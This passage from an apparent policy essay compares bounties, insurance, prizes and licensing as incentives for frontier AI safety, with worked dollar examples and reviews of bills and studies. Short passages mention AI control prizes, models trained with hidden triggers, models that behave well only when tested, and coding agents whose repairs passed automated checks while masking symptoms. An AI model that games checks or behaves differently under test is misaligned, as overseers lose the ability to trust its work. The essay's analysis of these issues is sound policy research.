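3. Anyone can investigate. The first person to prove an offence in court collects the bounty, which comes out of the fine.
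4. The insurer pays immediately, then deals with the offender under their contract. The contract might allow higher premiums, closer monitoring or even imprisonment.

In the running example, suppose the fine is $600 million and a developer that skips the precaution has a 10% chance each year of having to pay it. The insurer expects to lose $60 million a year, so it raises the premium by that much. The developer pays this increase from the start, even if no one ever catches it, so it saves nothing by skipping. If bounty hunters raise the chance to 40%, the premium rises by $240 million instead.

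Insurance against these fines, like any insurance, works only if the insurer can tell who is careless. Insurers have a better chance of doing so here than with catastrophe cover, because nobody has data on AI disasters, while proven breaches of a safety rule could be common enough to learn from. The law also fixes the size of each fine in advance. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* emphasises that a fine needs only a broken rule, so the scheme can work before any disaster. This is its strongest advantage over liability, particularly for people who worry about extinction. The scheme also depends less on a regulator having enough money and political support to look for violations.

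Some advocates would go further and make advancing AI an offence in itself. A large project needs many skilled people, and each of them could claim a bounty by reporting the others. Insurers might also charge more to anyone they suspected, such as a buyer of many AI chips. But "advancing AI" could describe much of ordinary software research, and bounty hunters would have good reason to start with whoever was easiest to convict rather than with the largest developers, which could afford good lawyers or move abroad. Legislators who wanted a ban would at least have to define it by something measurable, such as training compute, and enforcement would then be limited by how well that measure identified the work they wanted to stop.

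Extinction Bounties cites the success of the SEC and the False Claims Act as a reason for confidence in the scheme. That success is evidence for paying insiders, but much weaker evidence for private enforcement on this scale. The SEC decides which cases to bring and keeps most of the money. Fine-insured bounties would pay out nearly all of the fine, and this difference creates a loophole.

Suppose the developer asks a friend to report it. The developer pays the $600 million fine, and the friend receives the full amount as a bounty and returns it. If the law then prevents a second fine for the same breach, the developer keeps the $60 million it saved by committing the breach. To make this unprofitable, the state has to keep more than $60 million of the fine, so the bounty must be below 90% of it. For a $150 million fine, the bounty must be below 60%.

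A lower share, however, makes it easier for a developer to buy an insider's silence. An insider who could earn 30% of a $600 million fine, or $180million, might accept $200 million to stay silent, which would still save the developer $400 million. Buying off ten people would cost more than the fine, but a deal with only one or two could work. The best share is therefore probably higher than the SEC's 30% when very few people know of a violation, though well short of the whole fine. Criminal penalties for secret deals would help with both problems.

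The insurance half of the scheme also conflicts with existing law. Courts in many places refuse to enforce policies that cover fines for deliberate wrongdoing, because they don't want offenders to pass the punishment to somebody else. Hanson answers that the insurer passes the punishment back to the offender through premiums and contract terms. Legislators would have to accept that reasoning and change the law before anyone could sell these policies.

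Finally, rewards this large would attract professional bounty hunters. Employees already have lawful access to a company's records, but an outsider might bribe staff or break into computers. Stealing a model's weights to prove that the developer guarded them badly could do more damage than the original violation. The chip-smuggling bill normally bars rewards for information obtained by crime, and any bounty for reporting AI developers would need a similar rule with no exceptions.

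## Funding safety research with prizes

Regulators and insurers can require the $60 million precaution in the running example because it already exists, but they can't require one that nobody has invented. Suppose five developers each run a 0.1% yearly risk of a $200 billion accident, and research could find a cheap new way to halve that risk. If all five used the method, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. But a developer that could pay for its own accident in full would gain only $100 million a year, and the developer worth $20 billion would gain only $10 million. Once the method was published, the other four developers could copy it for free.

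### When a prize beats a grant

Economists call grants push funding and prizes pull funding. A grant funder has to guess which applicants will succeed, and applicants know things about their prospects that they cannot easily prove. Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (2026) argues that a prize works well when the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to check. Mathematical proofs are the ideal case, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

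A grant works better than a prize if the funder can't describe what it wants, or if the people it hopes to fund can't afford to work for years on the chance of being paid. A grant is also better when researchers need to share partial results and failed approaches, which are often the most useful things to share in a young field. A prize gives contestants a reason to hide these from one another until the contest ends.

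### Choosing the target

Delaney sorts safety problems largely by how well a judge could recognise success:

| Problem | How testable | Possible prize |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how computing power is used | Good | A device, within a set cost, that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them |
| AI control | Fair | A weak model that reliably catches a stronger one misbehaving |
| Interpretability | Fair, for narrow puzzles | Finding the hidden trigger that somebody planted in a model |
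| Alignment | Poor | A large award if a panel of researchers agrees that somebody has solved it |
| AI policy | Poor | Probably none |

Hardware is best suited to prizes because engineers can specify what a device must do and then try to defeat it. A regulator could use such a device to check that a data centre was not training an unlicensed model. There has already been a small contest of this type in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to whoever found the trigger in a model they had tampered with. But interpretability research trends change quickly, so a prize for one technique may look pointless a year later.

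"Solving alignment" means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A model that passes every test might have learned to behave well only when tested, so a prize panel could award billions for a method that fails later. In a 2022 investigation, the research organisation Rethink Priorities favoured dividing the subject into smaller questions and thought several $10 million contests would probably do more than one $100 million contest. The investigation took its author about 16 hours, so its suggestions are sensible but preliminary.

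A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that the problems with the clearest tests may least need a prize, because an AI system can work on them by trial and error. The author replied that prizes should go to problems with an explicit goal but no known method, which AI systems doing research handle worst. Human researchers' advantage on these problems may not last, but if AI makes attempts cheaper, the prize can be smaller.

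### Writing the test

Suppose a funder offers a prize for the monitor that catches the largest share of a stronger model's harmful actions. A monitor that flags every action would win but be useless, so the funder also limits false alarms, perhaps to 1% of harmless actions. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a monitor at that limit still raises about ten false alarms for every harmful action. A company might switch it off, so the limit has to be much lower than 1%.

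Entrants can also tune a monitor to known examples, so the final test needs examples they have never seen. For the Netflix Prize, Netflix offered $1 million for a set improvement in predicting how its customers would rate films, and measured the error on ratings that entrants had not seen. Three teams merged and won after three years.

Some safety tests also measure a model's general ability rather than its safety. Arbel cites studies in which scores on safety benchmarks rose along with general ability. A prize for the best score could therefore go to whoever trained the most powerful model. A funder could avoid this by giving every entrant the same model and rewarding only the improvement in its score.

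The funder could leave the decision to expert judges instead, but then entrants work on impressing the judges. The LessWrong essay describes a contest in which XPRIZE, a foundation that organises large prizes, added rules midway and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams met the objective criteria but failed a subjective round, and XPRIZE paid no grand prize. Fewer people will invest in the next contest if they suspect that the funder can refuse to pay.

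### Setting the amount

Suppose a serious attempt to find the new safety method costs $40 million, and each entrant has a 25% chance of winning. On average, a prize of P is worth 0.25 × P to an entrant, so entering makes sense only if P is at least $160 million. That equals the combined costs of four entrants, three of whom get nothing. The prize costs the funder $120 million more than a $40 million grant to the winning team would, but the funder doesn't need to know in advance which team will win.

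This figure assumes that entrants don't mind risk, but most people and small companies do. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner, as economists often assume, a company worth $1 billion would need a prize of about $170 million to enter, and a company worth $100 million would need about $403 million. A university group that can't raise $40 million won't enter however large the prize is.

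*Pulling on AI safety with money* suggests that investors could pay for attempts in return for a share of the winnings. They can back many teams at once, so they mind the risk less, but they expect a return. If they put up the money three years before the award and want 20% a year, the $160 million becomes about $276 million.

Delaney thinks paying later favours the funder, because a donor whose investments are growing quickly can promise a prize now and pay it out of the gains. A reader of the post replied that the delay helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. Otherwise the entrants will want compensation for what their own money could have earned.

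A bigger prize also attracts more entrants. At $400 million, ten teams could each spend $40 million on a 10% chance and break even, so together they could spend $400 million to produce one method. That may be worth it if the teams try different approaches, because it's more likely that one will work, but much of the money is wasted if they all repeat the same steps. If each $40 million attempt includes $10 million for identical testing equipment, the funder could instead pay one team $10 million to build the equipment and share it. Each attempt would then cost $30 million. With four entrants, the prize could fall from $160 million to $120 million, and the funder would spend $130 million in total.

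The winner may also gain customers or fame, which lets the funder pay less. Rethink Priorities found only a weak link between the size of a prize and the attention it attracts. A commenter on the forum copy of *AI safety prizes* goes further, arguing that prize supporters overrate large prizes and underrate finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it cheap to take part. That seems right for essay contests but less convincing for a $40 million engineering project, which needs money to pay engineers.

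The prize money could come from taxes, donors or the indemnity fees that Trout proposed. Even a $403 million prize would be a bargain if the method prevented $500 million of harm a year, but developers would have to adopt it.

### Judges, publication and interim awards

The best-qualified judges often work for frontier developers, which may be competing for the prize or selling the product being tested. A funder can reduce this conflict of interest by having judges apply a published test and barring them from judging any contest their employer enters. It should also let entrants appeal to someone other than the judges. Donors need to be kept separate from the judging too. Delaney suggests that employees of AI companies could endow a prize if independent judges ran it under clear criteria.

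Winners should have to publish their method to be paid, since the reason for using public money is to let rivals copy it. The funder may need an exception for work that would help attackers, such as a way to find weaknesses in a model's defences. A grant with security rules is probably better than a public contest for such research.

Interim awards go to teams that have made progress but haven't finished. They keep poorer teams in the contest, and if the funder requires recipients to publish what they have so far, the awards also reduce duplicated work. A team can also receive one for a useful failure, because it saves other teams from trying the same thing.

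### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used most of these ideas in its AI Cyber Challenge, a cybersecurity contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, so they knew what a successful system should find.

After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the seven best teams, out of $29.5 million for the whole contest. To accept the money, teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software after the final. For the final, each team also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for using AI models. The top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

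The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% and repaired 25%. The two rounds used different programs, and general-purpose AI models improved in the year between them, so the progress can't all be credited to the prize. The systems also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, according to a later count in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by several of its competitors and organisers.

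The study also shows how hard it is to write a good test. Zhang and colleagues had two AI coding agents repair the planted flaws, then checked automatically that each repair stopped the crash and left the program working. Experts who read the repairs that passed found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% and 21% of the repairs they submitted were still wrong. A prize for AI safety would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, because judges of software repairs can at least check for a crash.

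DARPA's scoring penalised inaccurate submissions. Without the penalty, the company Theori would have taken second place from Trail of Bits, so its inaccurate submissions cost it $1.5 million. Learning from the semifinal, the organisers stopped requiring a team to prove a flaw itself before it could earn credit for repairing it. They also held three unscored practice rounds before the final.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether a team's system kept running for the full 143 hours. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some of the systems. They think an entrant that reliably applied fairly basic techniques could have finished in the top three. Rewarding reliability made sense for DARPA, which wanted working tools, but a funder looking for a new scientific idea would want a different test.

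The published systems are still not easy to use. They ran on large cloud setups with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while small software projects need something that works on a single machine. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million for teams that integrated the technology into software for critical infrastructure. A prize for a safety method would similarly need some money to get developers to use the method.

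### A prize bill and a grant programme

The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would make such contests routine. The National Science Foundation would choose specific, measurable challenges in 16 categories and publish the success metrics and validation methods in advance. Each winner would get at least $1 million. The foundation would also have to hold a contest on cancer, with a minimum prize of $10 million. An existing law on prizes would allow awards above $50 million.

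The last category covers interpretability, privacy, bias and several other topics as well as safety, so the foundation could run the programme for years without offering a safety prize. The bill also provides no money. The foundation could accept contributions from other agencies, charities and companies, but could not consider them when choosing winners. Individual winners would have to be American citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many safety researchers.

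The $1 million minimum prize would attract only cheap projects. A team with a 25% chance of winning would break even on average if its attempt cost $250,000. That might pay for a few months of work on a narrow interpretability puzzle, but not for developing a new kind of chip.

According to Senator Cory Booker's office, senators from both parties introduced the bill in February 2026, and Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, is a sponsor of the House version. The bill has made little progress. The House version was still in committee on 1 September, according to PolicySoup's tracking page *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, and it too will lapse in early January.

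Britain chose to fund safety research with grants. Its AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that also has money from companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

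Grants suit this work better than prizes because few people agree on what a solution to alignment would look like, and most academics couldn't pay for the research themselves. But a grant programme depends on the funder choosing well and continuing to pay. The government announced a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. If a prize fund set the money aside at the start, researchers could be more certain that it would be available, though they might not win it.

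### Paying for vaccines by the dose

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a stated standard. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had little reason to supply the vaccine to people who couldn't pay much, and they feared that governments would force the price down once the factories existed.

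Under the scheme, manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply doses at no more than $3.50 each, and the fund added a subsidy to the first doses they sold. A manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, out of a projected need of 200 million, and each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

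More than 150 million children have received the pneumococcal vaccine, which *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) estimates has saved 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. A suitable vaccine was already in late trials, so the commitment mostly paid for factories and distribution, not invention. The paper compares the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, supported over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

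Kremer and his co-authors helped design the scheme, and two vaccines can differ in many ways besides how donors pay for them. Still, Gavi's own evaluations reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation summary* finds that the commitment sped up supply and uptake but does not give it sole credit, and a later Gavi evaluation adds that demand might have been high without it. This is reasonable evidence that a promise to pay for results can bring a nearly finished product to more people sooner, but we can infer little from it about whether such a promise would produce a new idea.

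Some activists thought $3.50 was too much, and both companies did continue to supply the vaccine at $2.90. Kremer and colleagues respond that paying too little is a worse mistake than paying too much. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. The same reasoning favours a generous prize for AI safety, because a contest that nobody enters can waste years.

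Delaney suggests a similar commitment for devices that restrict what a data centre can do. A funder with $160 million could pay $16,000 towards each of the first 10,000 devices that data centres install. If the data centres also had to pay part of the price, the funder would avoid subsidising a device that passed the test but was a nuisance to use. However, companies with a nearly finished product have the strongest reason to lobby over the specification, and politicians prefer results while they are still in office. Both pressures favour modest targets over the distant ones that most need public money.

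### Rewards when rules are blocked

Arbel's case for tax credits and medals is partly political. When he made it in April 2026, the White House was trying to limit state AI laws, and industry was fighting even mild rules. A tax credit is easier to pass because it doesn't force anyone to do anything. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research into rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed how they spent it, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. Philip Fox made a similar argument for a large international research fund in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025). He roughly estimated that the world was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment.

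Rewards may also improve later rules, because once some developers use a safeguard, courts and regulators can treat it as a standard for the others. The political obstacles have shrunk since the November elections, but there is still a case for doing what Congress will accept now.

His evidence that recognition changes behaviour is weaker. Workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about half their industry's average, but safe workplaces are the most likely to join. An AI safety medal would have the same problem, because the developers that competed for it would probably be those that already cared about safety, or about looking safe.

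A reckless developer can decline the reward. The precaution costs the developer worth $20 billion $60 million a year and gains it only $10 million, so a subsidy would have to exceed $50 million a year to persuade it. It would want far more if it expected the precaution to slow it down in a race worth billions. Arbel accepts that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard.

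A developer that doesn't adopt a prize-winning safety method may pose more catastrophic risk than all the others combined. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth, more careless one has a 1% chance. If a prize produces a method that halves a developer's risk, and only the four careful developers adopt it, the combined risk falls from about 1.4% to 1.2%. If only the careless one adopted it, the combined risk would fall to 0.9%, but that developer is the least likely to do so until a licence requires it.

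## Connecting the four instruments

Combining the four instruments is useful mostly because the people who run one have information or powers that the people who run another lack. For example, the licensing authority may hesitate to require a prize-winning method until someone has shown that it works outside a contest. An insurer could supply that evidence by trying the method on a few customers.

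Licensing is the natural way to enforce the duty to insure, because the authority can refuse a licence to any developer without a policy. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests requiring a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover as a licence condition, and compares this with the liability requirements for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. Licence conditions also define which violations employees could be rewarded for reporting. The authority can use their tips to decide where to inspect, and insurers can use the inspection results to adjust each developer's premium. The authority can then use insurance claims and reports of near misses to identify licence conditions that are too weak.

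Insurers have helped to turn new safety methods into rules before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which certified electrical products, and in 1959 founded an institute for highway safety, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. The institute rated how well cars protected people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. (All three authors work for or advise a company that develops standards for AI insurance, so they have an interest in the comparison.)

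### One licence year

In January the developer worth $20 billion applies for its annual licence. A joint pool backed by the government sells it $150 billion of cover, far more than anyone can buy today. The premium is $75 million a year if the developer takes the $60 million precaution and $150 million if it doesn't. The authority confirms the policy with the pool and makes the precaution a licence condition, with a $150 million fine for dropping it.

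On 1 April a manager moves the people who run the precaution onto a product that is behind schedule, which saves the developer $5 million a month. An engineer notices and reports it to the authority in June, with staffing records as evidence. The authority sends inspectors on what looks like a routine visit, without telling them who made the report, and they confirm the problem by the end of June.

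The authority fines the developer and forbids it to start new training runs until the precaution is working again, which takes until the end of September. It also sends the finding to the pool, which adds $37.5 million to the premium by charging the higher rate for the six months without the precaution. The developer has saved $30 million and paid $187.5 million. The delay may hurt it even more if it is racing its rivals. The engineer receives between $15 million and $45 million at the usual American rates.

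The pool never learns the engineer's name, because it has a contract with the developer and a dispute over a claim could bring its files into court. In October it tells the authority that two of its other customers have let the same precaution lapse for shorter periods. When the licences come up for renewal, the authority requires every developer to report any interruption in the precaution within a week.

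Meanwhile, a university team has won a prize for a method that costs $10 million a year and halves the remaining risk. Adopting it would reduce the pool's expected claims by another $37.5 million a year, so the pool offers a discount of that size. The developer then adopts the method before any rule requires it. A year later, the authority has enough evidence to make the method a condition of every license.

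This last step works only if the cover is enormous. With a $2 billion policy, a fair discount for the new method would be only $500,000, so no developer would spend $10 million to get it. The authority would then have to rely on the contest results or pay for a trial itself.

Linking insurance to the licence also gives insurers unusual power, because a pool that is the only seller of the required cover can close a developer by refusing to insure it. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but still bars them from organising boycotts, so a mutual owned by AI companies could not arbitrarily exclude another one. A developer that the pool rejects should also be able to appeal to the authority and buy temporary cover, at a high price, until the authority decides.

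### Fines, secrets and duplicated work

If the developer's policy had also paid its fine, the manager's decision in April would have looked much safer. The compulsory policy should therefore cover harm to other people and exclude fines. Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties are an exception, because they rely on the insurer to charge the offender for the risk of a fine. A government that wanted to try them should require a separate policy, so that an insurer with only a rough idea of catastrophic risk does not end up covering fines for a flat premium. After an accident, the developer may not have enough assets to pay both the fine and the victims' claims, so the victims should be paid first.

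Bounties could also make developers less frank with insurers. An insurer's engineer who visits a developer needs frank answers about what has gone wrong. If that engineer could collect $45 million for reporting a violation, the developer would have its lawyers sit in on every meeting. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that even without bounties, customers withhold internal data for fear that the insurer will use it to dispute a claim. Insurers may not want the data either, because an insurer that scans a customer's network, finds a weakness and does nothing can be sued for professional negligence. The article's author learned this at a cyber insurance agency.

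One answer is to bar insurers' and verifiers' staff from rewards but require them to report serious violations that the developer doesn't fix by a set deadline. That gives the developer time to correct an honest mistake and gives the insurer a clear duty. The law could also stop an insurer from refusing to pay victims because the developer withheld information. The insurer would pay them and then try to recover the money from the developer. Developers would still be more guarded than they would be without bounties, but they would have less reason to hide small problems.

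Licensing authorities and insurers can also rely too heavily on each other's checks. An insurer may assume that the authority inspected a licensed developer thoroughly, while the authority assumes that the insurer, with billions at stake, must have looked closely. They could agree in writing that the authority will test models and the insurer will inspect security and staffing, and each could repeat a random sample of the other's checks.

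Shared reports should also show how far readers can rely on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor depends heavily on what the company provides, and the auditor can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels were not yet feasible when the paper was written in January 2026. The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. In the running example, the report that earned the developer its lower premium would have lapsed when the manager reassigned the team.

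A prize can waste money by paying for what developers must do anyway, so the funder should reward only what goes beyond the licence conditions in force when it announced the contest. The authority should also promise to wait, perhaps a year, before making a winning method compulsory. A developer would then have less reason to hide a better safeguard, because a $160 million award would more than cover the $10 million cost of having to adopt the method a year later.

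### What a certificate does in court

Safe harbours conflict with insurance more directly. With $150 billion of risk-priced cover, the $60 million precaution saves the developer $85 million a year, mostly in premiums. If certified developers owed nothing after an accident, that saving would vanish, because the insurer would expect no claims. Even a partial shield can remove the incentive to take the precaution. If a certificate halves the victims' chance of winning in court, it also halves the saving, to $42.5 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would take it only if the certifier required it.

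California considered this trade and eventually rejected it. Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it injured somebody, the certificate would have been a complete defence against any claim except intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a critical analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian, whose family could then sue neither the company nor the developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since what they found might help to prove intent.

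McNerney agreed to a weaker rule, under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The bill still stalled in a second committee that May. The version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), it passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0. Only the liability shield failed, although LawAI's essay on developers and their referees describes SB 813 itself as having failed.

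The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit that follows the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the amendments that added this wording. The wording may change little, because courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry practice, as a group representing plaintiffs' lawyers argued when it opposed the original bill. No developer has to hire a verifier, and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies as one. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day he signed SB 813, to create a state registry of AI auditors.

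Connecticut enacted its pilot in spring 2026, as part of the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, before California enacted SB 813. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office nevertheless calls SB 813 the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Connecticut's pilot gives certified companies a more definite benefit than California's law does, but with more conditions.

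According to the Connecticut General Assembly's April analysis of the bill (2026), each verifier proposes which risks it will assess, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the state approves this scope. If a victim later sues over injury or property damage, the company can show the court its certificate, but only if the harm falls within that scope. The company loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required. The certificate does not help the company in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. A verifier can lose its approval if a model it passed causes the kind of harm that verification was meant to prevent and the harm exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

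These conditions keep most of the incentive that immunity would remove, because a company still has to fix what the verifier finds and a victim can still win in court. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, so no one will know for some time how much weight juries give to a certificate.

Both states' rules matter mainly when a victim has to prove carelessness, because evidence of care would not help a developer under strict liability. Legislators who choose strict liability for catastrophes therefore need another way to reward certification, and the obvious one is a lower insurance premium. A lower premium also avoids the problem with safe harbours, because the developer keeps its full liability and the insurer decides how large a discount the certificate earns.

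### Who pays the verifier

California lets a developer pay its own verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot openly buy a certificate, but it can still hire a more lenient verifier the next year. In its analysis, the Senate committee warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards, and that the only penalty would be losing their designation. The committee also noted that Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of others would qualify.

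A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports licensed verifiers by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly, and that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But public companies pay their auditors, so the accounting example shows that verifiers need protection from the companies that pay them, as well as a licence.

LawAI's essay accepts much of the case for private assessors but objects to developers choosing and paying them. It proposes leaving the assessment to the provider of compulsory insurance, which loses its own capital if it misjudges the risk. In the running example, a pool that insured the developer for $150 billion and overlooked the missing precaution would undercharge by $75 million a year, while a verifier that made the same mistake would collect its usual fee and probably keep its client.

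However, a developer also chooses and pays its insurer. If insurers compete, a lenient one can win customers just as a lenient verifier does. An insurer providing only $2 billion of cover has no financial reason to spend more than $1 million a year on finding the missing precaution, because the precaution would reduce its expected annual claims by only that amount.

It is also unclear whether insurers could do the assessing themselves. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies lack of information as the market's most basic failure. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. It argues that even the cyber insurance market never developed a way to verify such things. Insurance Thought Leadership reaches a similar conclusion and calls for an independent layer of measurement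 between insurers and their customers. An insurer would therefore probably have to hire a verifier. That would still be better than leaving verification to the developer, who wants to pass, because the insurer may have to pay for the risk and so wants an accurate assessment of it.

Another option is to take the choice away from both of them. The licensing authority could charge every large developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign verifiers from an approved list, changing them every few years. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a framework from Anthropic that calls for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Brundage and colleagues also say that other ways of paying auditors should be explored urgently. In the meantime, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping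 for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors.

Even Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. If verifiers for catastrophic risks were assigned, a developer might get a slow or mediocre one and be unable to switch, but that seems acceptable for a handful of companies that could cause a catastrophe. The insurer could then use the assigned verifier's report and pay for further checks where it had doubts.

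### Paying regulators for what they prevent

How a verifier is paid may matter as much as who pays it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which a government pays private regulators to oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. A regulator that invests catches 60% of unsafe companies but ends up one unit of money worse off than one that doesn't. Regulators that don't invest catch no unsafe companies.

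Companies see their regulator's choice and then decide how to behave. They compete in pairs for a large prize. In the paper's main example, a company that skips safety work develops its system 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of a disaster that would lose it the prize. A company caught by the regulator must slow to half the speed of a safe company. With these values, companies left to themselves skip safety work, although society would be better off if they did it. The paper calls such cases the dilemma zone.

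The government can pay the regulators in two ways. With "bounty incentives", a regulator gets 1.2 units only when it catches an unsafe company. With "vigilant incentives", every regulator gets 1.2 units but has to return the money if the government discovers that it missed an unsafe company. A regulator's profit then depends on how companies behave:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, no testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, no testing |
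|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, good testing is never profitable for a regulator. A payment above about 1.67 units would make it profitable while every company was unsafe, but companies would then behave well whenever they faced a good regulator. With nobody to catch, that regulator would earn nothing and stop testing, and the companies could go back to behaving unsafely. Vigilant payments avoid this problem because they reward a regulator whose clients behave well. In the bottom row, good testing earns 0.2 units and no testing earns nothing.

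Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitate whoever is doing best. With bounties, the regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant payments, many regulators in the dilemma zone invested, and unsafe behaviour fell but did not disappear. Some companies drifted into behaving safely whatever their regulator did. As the top row shows, a regulator can then make more money by not testing, and the lack of testing eventually lets unsafe behaviour return.

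A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate did better on safety and eliminated unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would have preferred speed. Private regulators mostly avoided this because they stopped investing when they couldn't deter anyone. The paper counts this in favour of the market, but it also finds that overregulation is no longer an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. For catastrophic risks, the argument for private regulators therefore depends on whether they would detect more than a government could. The comparison can't settle that because both have the same detection rate.

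The model also leaves out the conflict of interest that worries LawAI, since it matches companies with regulators and doesn't let them shop around. Bova and colleagues expect companies in a real market to pay more to a regulator that is likely to judge them favourably. Vigilant payments also require the government to be able to find at least some of what a regulator missed. This is a good reason to keep capable inspectors in the licensing authority even if private verifiers do most of the checking.

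The result doesn't count against whistleblower bounties, because an employee learns of violations through ordinary work and doesn't have to invest in a testing laboratory or live on rewards. It is a more serious problem for the professional bounty hunters in Hanson's scheme, who would lose their income if they succeeded in deterring violations. Developers could start breaking the rules again once the hunters had left.

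An insurer's earnings look more like a vigilant payment. It collects the premium when nothing happens and loses money when it has missed something, but only if an accident follows, which is very unlikely in any one year. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year and must return it if the authority finds a violation the verifier missed. If the authority finds 30% of missed violations, overlooking the precaution costs the verifier $6 million on average, six times what it costs an insurer with a $2 billion policy. At realistic levels of cover, a fee that the authority can take back may therefore give a stronger incentive than the insurer's capital at risk.

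### What has to come first

A government is unlikely to introduce everything at once, and each instrument relies on things that take time to build:

| Instrument | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Prize | A result that judges can test, and money set aside to pay for it |
| Bounty | A clear rule, a fine large enough to share, and an office that can investigate tips |
| Insurance | A firm liability rule, data on incidents, a way to check safeguards, and a backer for the largest losses |
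| Licence | Tests or standards, people who can apply them, and the legal power to refuse |

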